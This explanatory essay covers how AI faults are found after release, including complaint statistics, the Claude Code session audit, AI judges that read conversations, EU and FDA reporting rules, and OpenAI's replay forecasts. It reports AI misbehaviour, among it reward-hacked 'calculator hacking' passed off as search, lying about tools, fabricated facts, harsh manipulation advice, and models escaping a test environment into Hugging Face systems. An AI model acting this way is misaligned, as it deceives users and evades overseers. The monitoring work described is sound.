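People can report only what they recognise as wrong. A user who enjoys flattery has no reason to complain about it, and a plausible false answer looks like a true one. Young children don't report defects in their AI toys. Often nobody is watching when a defect appears. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in a live session but may stay hidden in an automated process until several tasks later.

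Publicity increases reporting because people who would have ignored an odd answer now have a name for the problem and a place to post about it. Five hundred people repeating a viral post provide much less evidence than 500 who noticed the problem independently. The discussion can still help find the cause, as it did on Twitter, because people test each other's explanations.

*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. Problems with accuracy and reliability came up most often, and each chatbot had its own pattern of further complaints, such as privacy for Gemini and security for Claude. But the researchers collected top-ranking posts, so popular complaints were more likely to enter the data, and they had no figures for how much people used each chatbot. The results therefore indicate what people discuss but don't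 support ranking the chatbots by how often they fail.

Reports are even harder to interpret when the symptoms are vague. "It feels dumber" could reflect a lower reasoning setting or a lost history, or there could be no defect at all. In the Claude Code case, several changes overlapped, and InfoQ notes that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on.

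### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release, but OpenAI denied having degraded it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions from March and June. In an early draft, the June version of GPT-4 did far worse than the March version when asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime.

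Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task and that only the model's guess had changed. There was no evidence that it had lost a capability.

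Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, when it called about 99% of the numbers composite. The two tests probably gave different results for the March version because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues chose composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of the composites in that range have such a factor. The March version could apparently recognize many of these as composite.

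Telling the March version of GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version did not follow that instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The model may well have kept the ability but stopped using it. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that this is little comfort to a user whose prompts have stopped working.

The experiment did not settle the general complaint. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same numbers, and GPT-4 got better at some other tasks. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou as saying it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

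### When the users change instead

Another explanation, which sceptics gave in 2023, is that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that something like this happens. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for either one, a tie or "both are bad".

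The researchers took 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, that share rose steadily:

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair | 1.71 |
| Easy, single-message English prompts | 1.30 |
| Votes by the same voter | 1.90 |
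| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend during 2024. They still preferred the same models but were less satisfied with both models in a comparison. Seeing a strong model's answer did not make a person's next vote harsher, which suggests that standards rose gradually.

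The study has some gaps. The records contain no prompt text, so people may have asked harder questions in ways the researchers could not measure. The researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share. They also could not tell whether voters wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws. But the rise appeared in all 28 analyses of the main result and was statistically significant in 27.

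At this rate, an unchanged model's rejection rate would rise from 17% to 22% in three months, which a company could easily mistake for a fault. But gradual drift would not explain a jump within days of an update. A company can also correct for the drift by keeping an old version in its blind comparisons. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the drift for each of 18 models from votes that did not involve that model. Subtracting it reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

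### The audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

People who complained in spring 2026 that Claude Code had got worse were right. The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev describes as a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. She filed it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. *Thinking Depth Regression* (Agent Hypervisor, 2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the complaint's full text, which Claude wrote from the team's records.

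The audit covered 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. Much of it counted what Claude had done in 234,760 tool calls, such as reading, searching and editing files:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |
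| Runs of visible self-correction per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |

The audit also estimated how much Claude reasoned. By mid-March the files no longer contained the text of the reasoning, but each block of reasoning still had a coded signature. In 7,146 earlier blocks that had both, signature length closely tracked text length (a correlation of 0.97), so the audit used signature length to estimate the amount of reasoning. By this estimate, typical reasoning was 67% shorter by late February and about 75% shorter by early March.

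Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, replied to the main claims. Together with Anthropic's later report, his reply bears out some of them:

| Claim in the audit | Company's account |
|---|---|
| Claude reasoned less in March | Supported: Anthropic had lowered the default effort |
| Claude already reasoned less in late February | Partly supported: from 9 February, the new Opus 4.6 decided for itself how long to reason, which Anthropic thought generally worked better |
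| The decline tracked the removal of reasoning from view | Rejected as a cause: Cherny said this changed only the display |
| Reasoning varied with the load on the servers | Not supported |

Anthropic hid the reasoning in the same weeks that it lowered the default effort, so the effects of the two changes are easy to confuse in the audit.

InfoQ considers the audit's symptoms a close match for the three changes that Anthropic blamed, but the dates fit less well. The idle-session bug began on 26 March, so it can explain only the last week of data, and Anthropic added the length limits two weeks after the data ended. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes. That drop may have come from the new model, which decides how much to reason, or from a change in the team's work.

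The team's work changed between February, when it ran one to three simultaneous sessions, and March, when it ran five to ten or more across more projects. The "good" period lasted only two weeks, and most of the January records were missing. The audit also reports that a script for catching Claude's excuses and premature stops fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. The team seems to have written the script in response to those incidents, so the earlier zero is weak evidence that the behavior was new.

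Despite these flaws, the audit was much more useful than a complaint that Claude felt lazy. It counted how many files Claude read before an edit, which a user's rising standards don't directly change, though they may lead the user to swear more at the same answer. The counts also had dates, so the company could compare them with its own list of changes.

A short report can be even more useful if it leads staff to the right record. Within hours of his first reply, Cherny had read five transcripts from a user who supplied their feedback IDs. The company's data showed that these sessions had used high effort throughout, which ruled out the lowered default as the cause. Claude had invented details, such as a software version and a list of packages, on turns where it had done no reasoning. Cherny suggested turning off the setting that let Claude choose how much to reason. One user reported a huge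 improvement, but the user who had supplied the IDs still got poor results.

Anthropic later said that people who had used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples had made it possible to find and fix the faults. A technology executive quoted by LeadDev noted that the public explanation appeared about seven weeks after the first change. Fortune reported that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*).

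Users and journalists also offered weak evidence. Many suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power. The company said its systems were under strain but attributed the faults to specific technical causes. Nolan cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced security flaws in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the much older Opus 4.1, but a one-point difference is weak evidence of a decline. People can notice a real change and still be wrong about its cause, so a maker should check the observation even after rejecting their explanation.

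### Comparing complaints about two versions

Drug-safety agencies have a similar problem. They receive reports of side effects but often don't know how many people took the drug or how many kept quiet. One of their tools is the reporting odds ratio, which compares how large a share of the reports about each drug mention a particular symptom. An AI company could use it to compare versions of a model. Suppose it receives these reports:

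| | Mention forgetfulness | Mention only other problems |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 | 960 |
| Older versions | 60 | 5,940 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide across each row to get the odds that a report mentions forgetfulness. They are 40/960, or about 0.042, for the new version and 60/5,940, or about 0.010, for the older ones.
2. Divide the first result by the second. The reporting odds ratio is about 4.1.
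3. Find the uncertainty. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/40 + 1/960 + 1/60 + 1/5,940), or about 0.207. For a 95% interval, divide and multiply the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.207), which is about 1.5. The interval runs from 2.7 to 6.2.

The company can use this method without knowing how many people used each version. If the new version has twice as many users, or if its users complain twice as readily about everything, both numbers in its row double and the ratio stays the same.

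But a ratio of 4.1 does not mean that the new version forgets things four times as often. If a viral post about forgetfulness doubles those reports from 40 to 80, the ratio rises to about 8 with no change in the model. It also rises to about 8 if the company halves the other complaints by fixing an unrelated fault. If the new version is twice as bad in every respect, the ratio is 1.

The 40 reports also don't show how many people encountered the fault. There would be 4,000 affected users if one in 100 reported it, but 400,000 if only one in 10,000 did. The interval of 2.7 to 6.2 accounts only for random variation in the reports, not for publicity or people's willingness to complain.

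A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate. Engineers could read the 40 reports, look for a common feature and try to reproduce the problem. They can expect some false leads, as with any long list of checks. The same calculation can compare groups other than versions. For the idle-session bug, comparing reports from sessions idle for an hour with reports from other sessions would probably have given a much stronger signal.

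### Where reports go

Most companies have several channels for reports, and the more detailed ones take more effort to use. A thumbs-down takes a second but gives engineers almost no information. A feedback command that sends the transcript gives them far more, but the user has to share a conversation that may be private. Many people post on social media instead, where the company may not see the complaint and usually can't match it to a session.

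A separate reporting channel for each company also scatters the evidence. Ten toymakers might build products on the same language model and each receive two reports of the same odd behaviour. Each would see two isolated incidents, but someone who saw all 20 reports would suspect the model.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue for a more organised system in which AI companies run broad programmes for reporting flaws, modelled on the bug bounties that pay people for finding security holes. Legal safe harbours would protect researchers who report in good faith, and shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. They consider this urgent partly because some flaws carry over from one company's models to another's, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.

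Makers have some good reasons to be cautious. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models is more likely to leak if all five receive the details, and one of them may take months to fix it. A safe harbour could give an attacker an excuse. Transcripts may contain private information about people who never agreed to share it. A formal record of reports could help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about a defect, although that is also a reason for the public to want one.

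At ten minutes each, reading 5,000 user reports a day would occupy about 100 full-time staff, and many of the reports would be duplicates or false alarms. Software can sort them, but it may discard the one unusual report that describes a new fault.

Publishing ordinary quality faults carries a much smaller risk of misuse. An attacker gains very little from learning that a model forgets its reasoning after an hour's break, so a shared list of such faults would probably be the easiest place to start.

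## Monitoring units in everyday use

Field monitoring is the systematic observation of units in everyday use. A company needs it to learn how its product behaves, because most people who meet a fault never report it. The company chooses what to examine and how often, and it can include people who never complain. Because it also knows the exposure, meaning how much use it has examined, it can estimate how common a fault is, which it cannot do from complaints alone. If 30 of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations contain a fault, the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 0.4%.

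Google's in-service chip tests and Waymo's checks of its cars' data are both examples of field monitoring. For monitoring the most advanced AI models, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists information on how companies build a model into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and harms follow. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests judging the monitoring of AI agents by the serious actions it misses, the false alarms it raises, and the time it takes to detect and contain a problem.

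### AI judges that read conversations

No company could employ enough people to read millions of conversations, but a language model can read them. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT:

1. The company takes past conversations from users whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models.
2. A reasoning model, acting as a judge, looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
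3. The judge considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change. It explains the problem and quotes the evidence.
4. Models group the findings and summarise each group, so that staff can see patterns.

Monitoring everyday use can find faults that nobody has named in advance, which is a big advantage over a fixed test battery. One user felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centred. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources, named a different earthquake, and then insisted that there had been no recent one in the user's area. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do. A third made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro and lost all their data when the macro deleted whole rows. That fault would have been hard to see in the code alone, because ChatGPT's mistaken assumption about the request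 became clear only when the user ran the macro.

Some users didn't object to the fault. One wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT suggested increasingly harsh tactics. The user worried about whether she would reply but did not blame the advice. In another case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation because the message itself described distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

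Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. That makes them a good place to look, but most violations may still be elsewhere. For example, if the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, those conversations would contain only about 18% of all violations.

Like user reports, the method tends to miss people who are content, such as those who enjoyed ChatGPT's flattery or believed a false answer. A user's mood can also worsen because of bad news unrelated to the chatbot. OpenAI uses mood only to choose conversations for inspection and does not train its models to improve users' mood. This is sensible because a reward based on users' approval helped cause the flattery.

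The judges also make mistakes. OpenAI tested three of its models on real conversations and ones people had written to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 did better than o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at matching human experts' ratings of severity. Sheahan concludes that even models from about a year earlier were not capable enough for this work.

However, the test set contained far more bad behaviour than ordinary use does. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of good conversations. If half the test conversations contain violations but only 1% of real ones do, 98% of the judge's flags will be right in testing and 31% in ordinary use.

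As a check, OpenAI had judges compare GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 using only the text of conversations. The judges found, for example, that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, which matched public feedback and OpenAI's release notes. This agreement is good evidence that the judges can detect real differences between models, but weaker evidence that they can find a fault nobody knows about. A judge may also miss a habit it shares with the model it is judging.

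The monitoring excludes people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations. They may well differ from other users, for instance because they work with confidential documents, and a fault that mainly affects such work could go undetected no matter how much the judges improve.

### Tracking a rate over time

Once a company knows what to look for, it can count occurrences every day. A control chart plots the daily count and raises an alarm when the count passes a limit it would rarely exceed by chance.

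Suppose a company checks a million answers a day and normally finds the word "goblin" in 20 of them. Daily counts of rare, independent events typically vary by about the square root of the expected number, here 4.5. A common limit is the average plus three times that amount, or about 33. If nothing has changed, a count of 34 or more will occur about once a year.

If mentions rose by 175%, as they did after the launch of GPT-5.1, the expected count would be 55 and the chart would almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day. A rise to 25 a day would take about 20 days on average to detect, because the chart compares each day's count with the limit separately. A cumulative chart detects small, lasting changes faster. Each day the company adds the count minus 22.4 to a running total, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and investigates when it passes about 18. This method would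 typically detect the rise to 25 in about a week, with a similar rate of false alarms.

The calculation assumes that mentions are independent. One person writing a long goblin story could produce 40 mentions, so it is better to count users than words.

If the company charted every word and every kind of complaint, 5,000 charts with this limit would raise about 13 false alarms a day. To cut the total to one a month, the company would have to raise the limit from 33 to 42. It would then take more than two months on average to notice that a word had become 50% more common, compared with four days under the lower limit.

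Changes in how people use the product also cause false alarms. Suppose "goblin" appears in 1 of 1,000 answers in fantasy games and 1 of 100,000 answers elsewhere. If games grow from 1% of use to 2%, the word will appear in about 30 of every million answers instead of 20, even though the model hasn't changed. The daily count also rises with total use, since twice as many answers will contain about twice as many goblins. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends estimating exposure and harm separately, because a rise in incidents can come from either more harmful AI or wider use.

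Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, similarly argue for two separate statistical tests, of whether the data have changed and whether the model's performance has got worse. In the goblin example, the company could chart games and other uses separately and would see no change in either. But it would have to think of that division first, and an increase in fantasy writing outside games would still mislead it.

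### Comparing groups during a staged release

A staged release can largely separate the effects of an update from those of outside events if the company chooses the first users at random and compares them with a random group who keep the old version. Both groups experience the same news, school holidays and crazes, so a difference larger than chance would explain probably comes from the update. Volunteers and employees are less suitable as first users because they may use the product differently from everyone else.

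The table assumes 10 million messages a day, with 1% of users on the new version and another 1% as the comparison group. As in the earlier calculations, the targets are a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Change in the new version | Messages per version | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Broken replies rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 6 hours |
| Thumbs-down ratings rise from 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 | 1.6 days |
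| "Goblin" rises from 20 to 55 answers per million | 480,000 | 5 days |
| Task success falls from 70% to 69.8% | 825,000 | 8 days |
| "Goblin" rises from 20 to 25 answers per million | 14 million | 141 days |

Comparing the first group with everyone on the old version would shorten these times by a quarter to a half. But messages from the same person tend to resemble each other, which makes the times longer. If each user sends ten messages and the results from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the company needs 1.9 times as many messages. Staff may also check the results every day and stop as soon as a difference looks significant. With ten checks, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%, unless the company uses a stricter threshold designed for repeated checks.

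Testing an update with a small group for a week is a good way to catch obvious faults and a fairly good way to catch moderate declines in quality. It cannot detect harm that takes a month to develop, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. A fault that appears only when the servers are busy may also stay hidden until everyone has the update.

Rare faults take longer to appear in small fleets. If Waymo's whole fleet has 2,000 school-bus encounters a week, a first group of 1% of the cars would have 20. If the fault occurred in 1 of 130 encounters, the group would need about 20 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Waymo would do better to start with more cars or give the first cars routes with many school buses.

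### Monitoring without reading everything

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their employers' secrets and relatives who haven't agreed to be discussed. A company that let its engineers browse these conversations would find more faults, but it would also expose its users to gossip, leaks and demands from governments. Anthropic's limits on access slowed its search for the serving faults of 2025, but the delay was reasonable because those limits protect people.

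Anthropic's Clio system, which the company described in December 2024, lets analysts study conversations in bulk:

1. A model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description, again without private details.
4. The system drops groups that come from too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

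Grouping conversations lets analysts see, for example, how many people asked for help with job applications. It can also reveal what no single conversation would. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although each request looked harmless on its own.

Anthropic has since used Clio to report on the work people do with Claude. In 2025, Google researchers introduced Urania, a similar system that also adds enough random noise to guarantee mathematically that one person's conversations can barely affect the published result. This guarantee is called differential privacy.

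These protections hide the evidence that investigators often need most. A fault in 1 of 200,000 conversations would appear about five times in a sample of a million, so the rule against small groups would probably remove it. Random noise also tends to hide small groups. Summaries mostly record what a conversation was about, so a coding session with a stray Thai character in the answer might become "help with a Python program". If a group looks suspicious, an analyst who cannot open the original conversations will struggle to reproduce the fault.

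Narrow automatic checks can recover some of the information that summaries leave out. A program could count answers to English questions that contain Thai or Chinese characters and report only the daily total. This would have caught one of Anthropic's faults without anyone reading a conversation. A judge model could return only a category and a severity score. Engineers still need a full transcript to find a cause, so companies depend on users who agree to share one.

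### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires field monitoring of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Under Article 72, the provider (usually the maker) must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. A guide from Spain's AI regulator describes a system that records performance indicators and sends automatic alerts when they change, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*.

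Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Polish newspaper article *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* (Gazeta Prawna) lists what counts, whether the AI causes it directly or indirectly: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Providers must normally report within 15 days of learning of an incident, but within 10 days for a death and two for the most urgent cases, such as disrupted infrastructure. They can send an incomplete report first. Authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the law firm Freshfields.

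The dates are confusing because the EU changed the act in July 2026. Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk:

| Part of the act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and incident reporting (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
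| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both duties as in force, even for AI in regulated products, but a regulator probably could not enforce them before the classification rules apply. The guidance is also late. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish advice on monitoring plans, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the July changes, noted that the final guidance on incident reports had not appeared either.

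The amended act also exempts many existing products. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A robot model with fixed software could stay exempt for years, even if all its units share a defect. A product with frequent updates would probably lose the exemption sooner, depending on what counts as a significant change.

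Even if applied in full, the two articles would not cover most of the faults described so far. Cars come under separate vehicle laws, and a general chatbot is not usually high-risk. Providers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident, but Herbosch warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that future incidents may not be reportable.

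*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidance on Article 73 also neglects harm that builds up over many events, because it assumes one system causing one event. A model that gave slightly worse advice to a million people might never cause anything that looked like a serious incident.

### Medical devices in the United States

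The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Their makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Makers normally have 30 days to report, or five if the public is at unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

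Continuous monitoring is less firmly established. In draft guidance from 2025, the FDA said manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", according to *From Bench to Bedside*. But Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found such plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the agency. Makers can agree certain future changes with the FDA in advance and release them without a new application, which makes monitoring more important.

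In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Hospitals replied that manufacturers should do the monitoring and that many hospitals lack the resources for it, according to MedTech Dive. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that manufacturers wanted to rely on existing quality controls, such as complaint handling. Complaint handling is a poor substitute for monitoring, though, because a doctor may not notice when a program starts to miss slightly more tumours. Congress has since told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee devices after release.

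### Whether these duties bring faults to light

The FDA's database of adverse events is the best place to look for these defects in medical devices, since manufacturers have had to report to it for decades. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found only 943 reports for 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of the reports came from fewer than five devices, and most concerned either a machine that identifies microbes or a blood-glucose monitor.

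These products may simply have had more users or more conscientious makers. The database does not record how much people use each device, so nobody can turn the reports into failure rates. Important details were often missing:

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |

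The categories also fit AI badly. A report must describe a malfunction, an injury or a death, but a program may run as designed and still do worse on patients who differ from those in its training data. Babic and colleagues found two reports classified as deaths, and neither gave any reason to think the device was responsible.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Some devices were therefore recalled without any reported adverse event, so their faults must have been found in another way. Both rates were lower than those for other devices, which could mean that AI devices are safer or that their faults are harder to detect.

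Outside medicine, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 publicly known AI incidents since 2020. Internal monitoring had discovered only 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the rest. The 5% figure probably understates how well monitoring works, because companies may never disclose faults they find and fix early. Google's own tests and crash analysis caught 90% of the known defective machines on the server platform for which it published figures.

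Mumtaz and colleagues report signs of the monitoring required by Article 72 in 87.5% of the incidents that companies found themselves, but in only 5.3% of the others. Part of this gap comes from the method, which counted how an incident was discovered as evidence of monitoring. All the incidents also happened before Article 72 applied, so they cannot show whether the law works. To find out, regulators would need companies' internal fault records, including faults that never became public, so they could check how many faults were found by monitoring before anyone complained.

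## Replaying recorded use before a release

Field monitoring finds a fault only after some users have encountered it. Replay reruns the same kind of recordings with a version that the company has not yet released. The test cases come from real users, so the company doesn't have to guess the operational profile.

In June 2026 OpenAI described its version of replay, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

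1. Engineers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off just after one of the user's messages.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer in place of the old model's.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model checks each answer for the listed kinds. The share of answers with each kind is the forecast for real use.
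5. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real answers, and the company compares the two rates.

The last step makes it possible to check the forecast. An ordinary benchmark score can't be checked this way because it doesn't predict how often users will encounter a fault.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment and help with violence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. They left out business customers, the API, Codex, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

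### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were genuine predictions, since the team made the others after the fact. It registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but the team did not make all of them before the release. These are three good ones and three poor ones, per 100,000 answers:

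| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

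OpenAI's usual safety tests use difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models behaved badly. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with replay on nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. In 13 cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

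The gap is less impressive than it looks, because three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. On that topic, those prompts drew no bad answers from any of the models and so predicted no change. Without extremism, replay got nine out of ten right and the difficult prompts got seven, a difference that could easily be luck. But a fixed set of prompts can fail to register a change, which is a real weakness, and replay is less prone to it.

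For GPT-5.4, replay did not predict rates better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Replay came closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score on the registered statistical test was slightly worse. It was closer on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the nine whose rates changed less.

Williams and colleagues reasonably care most about the large changes. But a company doesn't know before release which behaviours will change, so it can't decide to trust replay only for those. A large forecast change is a good reason to investigate, but the forecast is not yet a reliable measurement.

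### Imperfect simulation and changing use

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these two errors, the researchers first replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own time in service, so any gap between the results and its real behaviour came from the simulation. They then compared those results with a replay of GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's time in service, which isolated the effect of changing use.

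Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the biggest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was generating the answers with different software from what serves customers, a problem it has since fixed. This is fairly encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't record next month's conversations in advance. However, the two errors sometimes cancelled out, so some of the good forecasts may have been lucky.

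Use also changes while a model is in service. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt probably caused some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get a broad mix, but now think that using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

By July, OpenAI had found a way to reduce the simulation error. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares replays of the new and old models on conversations from the same source. Anything artificial in the simulation affects both replays, so much of the resulting error should cancel. OpenAI used this comparison to predict that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 0.05% of answers to 0.07%, and that bad answers about mental health would fall by roughly 40%. It released the model anyway because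 it considered the absolute rates low.

The company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It could avoid this problem by keeping each version of the simulation and its grader until it has checked the forecasts made with them.

A company can also dismiss a bad forecast as a measurement error. Replay suggested that GPT-5.5 would more often pretend to be human and give overconfident answers. OpenAI thought its grader might be raising more false alarms for the new model and planned to investigate. The blogger thezvi replied in *GPT 5.5* that a company without time to investigate has to assume the worst until it does. That rule is safer, because forecasts offer little protection if a company can ignore the unwelcome ones.

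### Calculator hacking

The best evidence that replay can find a fault nobody has listed comes from calculator hacking, GPT-5.1's tendency to do arithmetic in its browser tool while presenting it as a web search. A user would see an answer that seemed to be based on research. If the arithmetic was right, a test that scored only the final answer would not have detected the fault.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a model that had learned to call its search tool superficially. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, like writing code just to pass the visible tests. Presumably, training rewarded the model for using the tool, whether or not the search served any purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour as using a calculator tool to avoid citations, which suggests that sources were also a factor.

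Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. The recordings came from GPT-5, which did not have this fault, but GPT-5.1 showed it when answering the same users. Replay can therefore reveal a fault that is absent from the recordings.

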